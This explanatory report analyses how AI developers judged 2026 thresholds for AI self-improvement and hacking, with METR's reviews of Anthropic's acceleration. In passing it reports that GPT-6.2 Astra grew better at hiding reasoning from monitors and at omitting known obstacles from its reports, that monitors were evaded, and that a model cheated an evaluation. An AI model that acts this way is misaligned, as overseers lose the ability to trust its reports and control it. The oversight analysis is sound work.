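OpenAI also seems to have applied a stricter standard than its own definition of High. Its written reasons were that Astra still could not solve every hard bug, and that doing well on a small training task does not show that a model can design and run a full-scale training run. Many mid-career engineers could not do those things either, and High requires only the equivalent of a very good mid-career assistant. Astra fixed 32 of 41 bugs that had delayed experienced researchers, so it is arguably close to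 that level already. The best defence of the ruling is that debugging is only part of an engineer's job, and that Astra may have been weaker at long projects without a clear answer.

On September 22 OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both scored slightly lower on debugging than the GPT-5.6 models with the same names, so it was easy for OpenAI to keep them below the High threshold.

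Then, 75 days after the first Astra ruling, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at High and GPT-6.2 Sol below it.

| Date (2026) | Model | AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Below High | High |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Below High | Critical |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Below High | High |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical |
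| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High | Critical |

OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally* deployed model at High, so an internal model may have reached High before the ruling.

OpenAI's own researchers give some independent reason to think that High was due. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff rather than go back to GPT-5.2. On a team of ten, that would make six people with the newer AI worth as much as ten with GPT-5.2, as if each of the six had gained two-thirds of a colleague beyond the help GPT-5.2 already gave. That is roughly the scale of help in OpenAI's definition, though METR's trial with developers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

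Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, was not surprised by the ruling and gave OpenAI credit for admitting it "rather than dodging". OpenAI also increased its monitoring and alignment checks, and the new card covers how self-improvement might lead to harm, whereas the GPT-6 Astra card had included such an analysis only for weapons and hacking. Mowshowitz thought these steps were real but doubted they would be enough when it mattered most.

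Other results in the card support that doubt. The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at hiding things from monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Both are serious faults in a research assistant, because people who use it for experiments also rely on its account of how the experiments went.

### Why hacking reached Critical first

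OpenAI was much quicker to announce a severe level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical there if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical because it never produced a complete working attack on a real target.

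On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. Four weeks later, OpenAI ruled Astra Critical and released it the same day.

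The main evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and supervised it, but they were not allowed to share ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

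Irregular, an outside company, got a milder result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest set of tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of Astra's successful attacks was on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still ruled Astra Critical. This case does not fit the survey respondents' fear that companies would play down dangerous abilities.

The two categories differ partly because a hacking claim is easier to check. An expert can usually tell within hours whether an attack works. To rule on High for self-improvement, OpenAI has to compare its researchers' present output with what they could do in 2024, and no single demonstration would settle that. A cautious company can act on the first working attack, but it has no equally clear point at which to act on research.

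If OpenAI ruled a model Critical for self-improvement and then moved as fast as it did in August over Astra's hacking skills, its promised halt could last only a few weeks. In OpenAI's example, a whole generation of progress would take about four weeks at five times the 2024 pace.

### Is the Critical level too late, and does anyone check it?

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes the most detailed case against the Critical level. It focuses on the lagging indicator, a fivefold pace of progress that OpenAI could sustain for several months. If "several" means six, the post estimates that about three years of progress would accumulate before OpenAI had to stop. Six months at five times the usual pace is two and a half years of progress, but a gradual rise to that pace would add more.

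The objection is right about the lagging indicator. The other route to Critical, an AI agent better than human research scientists, could trigger sooner, but OpenAI names no benchmark or method for recognizing such an agent, as the post points out. Anthropic's doubling would trigger much earlier than either route. But the comparison is less damaging to OpenAI than the post suggests, because Anthropic's threshold mainly requires security work, testing and reporting, while OpenAI's requires a halt. OpenAI relies on High for early warning, which it reached in November.

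The post also argues that nobody could measure the lagging indicator. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or explain how to tell when two steps between models are equal. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training. The estimate's uncertainty runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three, and the post concludes that even a fivefold acceleration might be undetectable. Its numbers don't support that conclusion, because a fivefold change is larger than a threefold uncertainty. Anthropic's twofold change, however, would be hard to detect on this measure.

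A third complaint is that OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without similar protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Because OpenAI makes that judgment itself, it can decide how strictly to apply the conditions.

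The post's best-known criticism is probably about the lack of outside testing. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator, while biology and cybersecurity each had at least two. OpenAI's next system card included METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in its self-improvement section. But for GPT-6 Astra, the closest ruling of the year, the self-improvement section again contained only OpenAI's own tests, although outside organizations had tested the model for biology and hacking.

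The post's proposed remedy is a halt once METR's time horizon passes two months, about as long as a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference would accept. An independent body would do the evaluation. By the post's estimate, this would leave roughly two years. Two working months are about 334 hours, or 3.6 doublings from METR's November figure of 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach two months around December 2027.

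A published number would be easier to enforce than "a generational improvement", but METR already struggles to measure horizons of a day or two, and cheating made its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. Until someone builds and times enough tasks that take weeks, OpenAI could dispute a two-month result as easily as a fivefold acceleration. A commenter on the post asked for an immediate stop instead. The post's author agreed in principle but thought a future threshold would be politically easier to accept.

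### What the pretraining record adds

The strongest evidence of faster progress at OpenAI in 2026 came from its record of pretraining loss, not from its rulings. The company published the record on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and OpenAI measured it on its own code.

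In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error. If that fraction were 10%, the first increase would cut the error from 1 to 0.9 and the second only from 0.9 to 0.81.

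This record is not enough to conclude that OpenAI has met its lagging indicator for Critical. The sevenfold speedup exceeds the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's definition and has lasted for most of a year, so OpenAI might have to consider whether it had met the indicator if it measured generational improvement by pretraining loss. But the earlier period used for comparison is not the 2024 baseline in that definition, and a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in what a model can do. Predicting OpenAI's code is also a narrow test, on which better training data for code could produce a large improvement.

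The record does not show what caused the change either. The Critical threshold requires a model to cause the faster progress, but people may have found the better methods, or OpenAI may have expanded its training runs unusually quickly. The company wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests it did not think this had begun.

Even so, the five tests behind OpenAI's rulings could not have detected the faster fall in loss, which began before the company placed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra below High. Those tests measure what a finished model can do on small problems in hours or days. The loss record is much closer to what the lagging indicator covers, because it measures how quickly the company's research is producing gains. OpenAI could make that indicator usable by naming a measure like this one, with a baseline, before the next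 dispute over the numbers.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

In 2025 Google DeepMind ruled that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Gemini 3 Pro had reached a critical capability level for machine-learning research. Gemini 2.5 Pro did set off an early-warning alert for cybersecurity. The company uses these alerts when it thinks a model could reach a critical level in the next few months.

Gemini 3 Pro already did well on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems that test research engineering. A score of 0 represents the starting code, and 1 represents a reference result by human experts. Epoch AI recorded an average of 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, close to the 1.1 that the median survey respondent had predicted for the best model of 2025. Respondents' forecasts were much more accurate for this test than for OpenAI's weapons ruling.

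A model can beat the human reference on RE-Bench and still be far from automating research. The benchmark's problems are well defined, give quick feedback and rarely require work on several things at once, whereas a company's researchers deal with millions of lines of code. Google DeepMind's critical levels refer to its whole research effort, so it had good reason not to count a score of 1.13 as crossing one.

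In October 2026, Google DeepMind said AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and organizational investment.

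By these figures, Google DeepMind had reached neither of its 2025 levels for AI research. The steady index means that progress had not accelerated, and people were still involved in nearly nine out of ten code changes, so AI had not automated the work either. However, these are the company's own numbers, and an outside evaluator might have wanted to test the explanation for the one model above the trend.

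On November 29, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind executive, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. AI might have become much more useful in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that models came out more often, which can happen without faster progress overall. AI could also have done a large share of the work while other sources of progress weakened, leaving the overall pace unchanged. That last case would not count as a crossing under Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, which compares progress with historical rates. It could have counted under the wording Anthropic used from April to July 2026, which compared progress with what it would have been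 without much help from AI.

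## How did Anthropic move from "not crossed" to "crossed"?

From May 2025 to November 9, 2026, Anthropic ruled that none of its models had crossed its AI research threshold. On November 10 it determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in its current ones. Earlier, when its models began to pass its tests of research skill, the company had turned first to staff opinions and then to measurements of how fast its models were improving. By the summer of 2026 one of those measurements was very close to a doubling, and METR later judged that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

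| Date | Subject of the ruling | Anthropic's ruling | Doubts and other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Below AI R&D-4 | |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below AI R&D-4 | |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below AI R&D-4 | Ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not crossed | Scored well above the earlier capabilities trend |
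| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Not crossed | METR: roughly on trend |
| Aug 2026 | All models up to July 15 | Acceleration below a factor of 2 | METR: 1.97 on one indicator, crossing plausible |
| Sept 1, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Acceleration in line with trends | |
| Sept 22, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not crossed | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Nov 9, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed | Anthropic called its assessment uncertain |
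| Nov 10, 2026 | The company's overall progress | Crossed | Based partly on expected future models |

### From tests to a staff survey

Anthropic's first rulings concerned AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. In May 2025 Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4 had not reached that level. The ruling was unlikely to be wrong, because the best models' time horizons were still around an hour or two and a junior researcher's projects take much longer.

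Anthropic still prepared for a model to cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. In summer 2025 it wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, similar to the affirmative case its policy would require for such a model. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A year later, outsiders learned through a similar arrangement how close Anthropic had come to its threshold.

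Anthropic also placed Opus 4.5 below AI R&D-4 in November 2025. The next ruling, on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, was much harder to support because Anthropic's tests had become too easy.

Tests of research tasks can show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold only if the model fails them. Opus 4.6 scored near the top, so the tests could no longer show whether it had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

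METR reviewed the argument in May and considered the survey weak evidence, partly because it was small and its answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The miscount made little statistical difference. If all 16 people had said no, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of similar employees who would say yes would still be about 17%, because 0.83^16 is about 0.05. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. A shared bias, like the one METR found in its 2025 trial with developers, is a bigger problem, and a larger sample would not remove it. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers and found that the median worker reported 1.4 to 2 times as much value from their work with AI, but warned readers to be sceptical of the size of that effect.

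METR's other main objection turned out to be more important. Anthropic had argued that its models could not automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might speed up AI research substantially long before automating all of it, and that this could be dangerous too. Six months later, Anthropic met its threshold through such a speedup, while its newest released model still seemed far from replacing its researchers.

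METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic therefore seems to have made the right ruling with a poor argument. It could not have used METR's better argument at the time, because a lack of public reports counts as evidence only after a model is released. For the same reason, that evidence is unavailable for models that a company only uses internally.

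METR's review was also out of date in one respect when it appeared. METR noted in its longer *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model the company had announced in April.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in ability over Opus 4.6. The model came out two months after Opus 4.6, but its score on Anthropic's capabilities index was more than eight months ahead on the earlier trend. A plot of the index over time now had a visible bend. Anthropic had just rewritten its threshold to refer to the pace of AI progress, so a bend was the kind of evidence to look for, but the company did not rule that the threshold had been crossed.

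A bend in the trend can have two causes. A company might train a much larger model than before, causing a one-time jump, and progress then continues at its old pace from a higher level. Or the pace of progress might have increased, in which case later models will move further and further above the old trend.

A one-time jump in an index is hard to tell apart from a lasting speed-up at first. Suppose the index normally rises 1.5 points a month and a larger model adds a one-time 6 points. Over the four months around the model's release, the index rises 12 points instead of 6, so its pace seems to have doubled. Over a full year, it rises 24 points instead of 18, or about 1.33 times the normal pace. If the pace had really doubled, the index would rise 36 points.

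The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, supported the one-time explanation. It 
belonged to Anthropic's line of smaller models, and its results fit the trend from before Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had greatly sped up all of Anthropic's research, one might expect Opus models to improve faster too. But research takes months to affect a finished model, and Anthropic may have made most of the decisions behind Opus 4.7 before its researchers had Mythos Preview.

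By November the one-time explanation was hard to defend. Mowshowitz wrote that it was still arguable from the public models alone, but not once the results from Anthropic's internal models were added. With those results included, the estimated speed-up was about 1.9, up from about 1.7 in an earlier system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Outsiders could not have known this in April because they had not seen the internal results.

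### "On trend" in a test about the trend

METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and it did better overall than an early version of Mythos Preview. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered most.

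METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities with these tasks. It considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that a more confident judgment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

Anthropic reached a similar view of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. It judged the model to be well below its human researchers and described the model's effect on the speed of its research as in line with current trends. It added that METR's test findings were consistent with its own.

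For that review, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's abilities and the company's controls, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's role in research at Anthropic. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. In one, called Sunlight, a model does open-ended research and writes a report. In another, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, it tries to speed up the training of a small language model under tight limits. A third covers conceptual arguments.

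This is much broader than a staff survey, but it is still better suited to the first part of Anthropic's threshold, replacing all its researchers, than to the second, doubling the pace of progress. A model can be "on trend" and still belong to a period of doubled progress if the trend itself has become twice as steep as it used to be. To rule that out, Anthropic had to compare the current trend with an older one.

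METR's questions about the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, were closer to what the threshold requires. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. These questions roughly match the acceleration Anthropic might expect and the acceleration it might already observe. However, METR stressed that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies.

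According to Mowshowitz, the Opus 5.5 system card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That could mean anything from a moderate speed-up to more than a doubling.

METR wrote the first drafts of its review summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version for each system card. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR could refuse to approve a misleading summary, but readers cannot tell what the first drafts contained.

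### The August report and the figure of 1.97

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that it covered the company's models up to July 15, including one called Model 2 that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, partly because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

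The report gave fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not met the first part of its test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discussed the report's scores for how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the newer Mythos 5 scored slightly lower at 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. None was close to full substitution.

The evidence on the pace of progress was much closer. Anthropic wrote in the public text that its leading indicators (signs of faster research that appear before it shows in finished models' scores) pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up in 2025, but it also believed that its models had been "a key factor" in keeping progress on the faster trend until July.

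The private version was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

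METR was right about this. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, and 1.97 times the pace would bring about a 76-fold gain (9^1.97). No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. The public wording was accurate as a best guess. The central estimate was slightly below 2 and more likely too high than too low, so a doubling was less likely than not. But readers could not tell from the wording that the company thought a doubling was plausible.

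METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

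A factor of 2 on one indicator would not have settled whether the threshold had been crossed, because Anthropic's test also depends on what caused the speed-up and where it seems to be leading. Someone who attributed most of the speed-up to more staff or computing power could accept the figure of 1.97, or even 2.1, and still think the threshold had probably not been crossed.

On the other hand, Anthropic could count a doubling that it expected but had not yet seen. By its own account, its leading indicators were just short of a doubling in July, and its models were helping to keep progress on the faster trend. If it expected that help to grow, it could have ruled in August much as it did in November. Its reasons for waiting may have been good, but the public part of the report does not explain them well enough for outsiders to judge.

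The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but it did not. Mowshowitz thought it should at least ask for one of the next report. METR reviewed the August report anyway, as part of a larger investigation for which Anthropic gave it extensive private data. The public therefore learned of the 1.97 figure about twelve weeks after the report came out.

### Sixteen days in autumn

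Anthropic used the prospectus for its public share sale to announce that it had crossed the threshold. It filed the first version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and amended it twice in the next fifteen days, changing the paragraph on AI research each time.

In the October version, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". On November 2 it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It did not say which period it meant, so it might have been wrong about the pace of its progress when it made any of its earlier rulings that it was below the threshold.

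In the same amendment, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic still stated in the prospectus that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

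Three days later, METR published its review of the August report and its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic already knew at least part of what METR would say, because it had reviewed the text for redactions. It is unclear how much METR's work influenced the ruling, since Anthropic has attributed the ruling only to its own expectations and rate of progress.

On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The company wrote in the system card that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers. It also did not think the model had met the threshold by accelerating progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". It said it would soon publish more on overall trends in acceleration.

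METR had written its summary in the system card by September 23, nearly seven weeks before the card's date and before it finished its assessment of the whole company. It directed readers to that assessment, where the version of the model it had tested appears as "Model 3 Early". The card included METR's doubt that the model could fully automate AI research, but not its newer conclusion that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

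The next day, November 10, Anthropic filed the second amendment, in which it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model, and wrote that it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

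US law makes a company liable for important misstatements and omissions in a prospectus, which is an advantage over a system card. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to disclose the determination once it had made it. But it may also have had some incentive to overstate AI progress, since a warning about a risk rarely gets a company sued and some investors may regard faster progress as a reason to buy. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offered 825 million shares from the company and existing shareholders at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

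### Can both November rulings be right?

The rulings of November 9 and 10 are compatible. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one model, whereas in the prospectus it assessed how fast its models as a group were improving, and the policy allows it to "observe or expect" a doubling. A company can truthfully say that its latest model has not brought about a doubling and that it expects the next ones to do so.

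There is a good reason to allow expectations. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, such as the test scores of finished models. By the time those scores show faster progress, the research responsible is months old. If research is speeding up, a company that waits for the scores may have begun training a much stronger model before it makes its ruling.

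Outsiders can check very little of the ruling. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publicly discussing some material, including forecasts of metrics for future models. METR did see such forecasts, so the ruling is not entirely unchecked, but its assessment five days earlier did not include an opinion on the November 10 determination itself.

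In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly to the system card's ruling on AI research because METR had just estimated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the second biology threshold and tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low.

The objection is a fair criticism of the card, but less fair as a criticism of the model. Pace is a property of a series of models, so it makes little sense to ask whether a single model has doubled it. Anthropic could reasonably say that Mythos 5.2 on its own did not meet the test. However, the policy's reference to expected progress also applied on November 9, and the company had warned a week earlier that it might meet the threshold imminently. Its expectations are unlikely to have changed much overnight. The company-wide decision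 was probably nearly complete when the card came out, and the card would have been much more informative if Anthropic had said so.

### What Anthropic has to do now

The determination requires Anthropic only to carry out a set of plans, most of them for security and oversight. It does not require the company to stop training or releasing models.

The most ambitious is an "eyes on everything" state, as the policy calls it, in which AI systems would search Anthropic's logs of critical development work for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. This addresses a danger the company described in its prospectus, that as Claude does more of the work, Anthropic may lose sight of some processes, and they may become difficult for any group of people to understand and control.

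That plan depends on reliable AI monitors, and a METR researcher had got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort earlier in the year. More complete records would help, but if similar models do the research and monitor it, they may miss the same problems.

Anthropic would assess its models' alignment using adversarial testing, in which people or AI systems try to provoke bad behaviour, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its target for safeguards against misuse was easier to check than most. It aimed for its internal testing to find more ways around them than all participants in its established bug-bounty programs combined.

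Zinner points out that the policy separates these plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The threshold was supposed to mark the point when much stronger precautions are needed, but the only precautions Anthropic has committed to at that point are those it thinks it can take even if its competitors don't.

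Progress on the plans should appear in the company's risk reports. The next one is due by mid-February 2027 if Anthropic keeps to its limit of six months between reports. It may also be the first real test of the rule on outside review, which applies only if a report covers a model past the threshold. Anthropic ruled on its overall progress and has not named a model that crossed, so under a narrow reading of the rule it could argue that no current model triggers a mandatory review. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, since outside review matters more when a ruling is based on private forecasts than when it is based on published test scores.

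### Who saw it coming?

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in its recommendations for the White House's AI action plan that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use all the digital tools available to a person working remotely, carry out complex tasks on their own for hours, days or weeks, and control physical equipment through a computer.

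The November determination fell within that period, but it does not show that the forecast came true, because the forecast was about how capable AI would be and the determination was about how fast AI was improving. AI could double the pace of research without being as good as the best scientists, and even AI that good might not do so if the company lacked the computing power to run enough experiments.

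By early December 2026, Anthropic's models had some of the abilities the company had predicted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists two solved open problems in black hole physics and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the model completed in 30 hours. But Anthropic ruled that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. An AI as good as a Nobel laureate in most fields, including computer science, should be able to do most of that staff's work, so the forecast had not fully come true for released models. If "early 2027" means the first three months of the year, the forecast's deadline is the end of March.

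The company's second forecast, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, came true in eight days. Anthropic deserves little credit for the prediction because it controlled the outcome, but the forecast was a useful warning, from which investors learned that a ruling was near.

Some of the best-informed people outside Anthropic expected much less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

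The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI's effect was about 1.7 times. If so, the gain (0.7) was more than twice the top of Greenblatt's range (0.3). At the low end of METR's uncertainty, the effect would be about 1.2 times, which is within the range. Greenblatt's forecast looks too low, but METR's evidence does not rule it out.

Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result and argued that the companies had been giving the same warning for some time. Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, and Brinsa reported that Amodei's first concern was AI's growing role in building its successors. Greenblatt deserves some credit for giving a numerical range before the result that others could check, which is harder than being unsurprised afterward.

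METR's May review was probably the most useful early warning from outside Anthropic. METR did not predict a date, but it pointed out that research could accelerate greatly while people were still doing much of it, a possibility Anthropic's argument had missed. Shortly before Anthropic made its determination, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment and the policy, and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic reached the same conclusion within five days of the assessment.

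Forecasts can still be tested against the other part of Anthropic's threshold, which requires models that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost. In November, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Anthropic could declare the doubling on expectation alone, but it would be hard to declare full replacement that way, because the words "observe or expect" apply only to the pace of progress.

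## Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before, and AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up. METR reached both conclusions in an assessment it published on November 5, 2026, five days before Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold. Public evidence gives decent support for the doubling, although some reasonable analyses give a figure well below 2. The conclusion about AI's share depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. If METR is right about that share, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, a little less than a doubling.

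### What METR saw

Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic invited METR to review its data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use.

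METR's access was unusually broad. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. The division matters here because a company could make faster progress without any help from AI by moving computing power from safety to capabilities.

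METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic controlled what METR could publish about the evidence but left the methods and conclusions to METR.

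### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's public estimate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR compared how steeply the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = slope since October 2025 / slope from March 2024 to October 2025

For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access, which puts them on the same timeline as public models. The resulting ratio was 1.9, meaning that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*. With a ratio of 1.9, the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year.

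| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same but with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

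The 95% interval allows for chance variation, assuming that METR chose the right method. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the answer depends on the method, and it is a better guide to what outsiders should believe. That range runs from hardly any acceleration to well past a doubling.

The 1.4 figure fits METR's conclusion least well. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the comparison with other companies is the misleading one. Anthropic may also have accelerated while some of its competitors did not. Google DeepMind said in October that its index had risen at a steady rate, and adding a company like that to the data would lower the ratio.

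dprkay's objection is about the shape of the line. Mythos Preview scored so far above Anthropic's smaller models that it seems natural to allow for a one-time jump when it appears. Anyone who does that still finds a steeper slope afterwards, but only by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7. METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change of slope, dprkay accepts, but a combination of the two fits the published points quite well.

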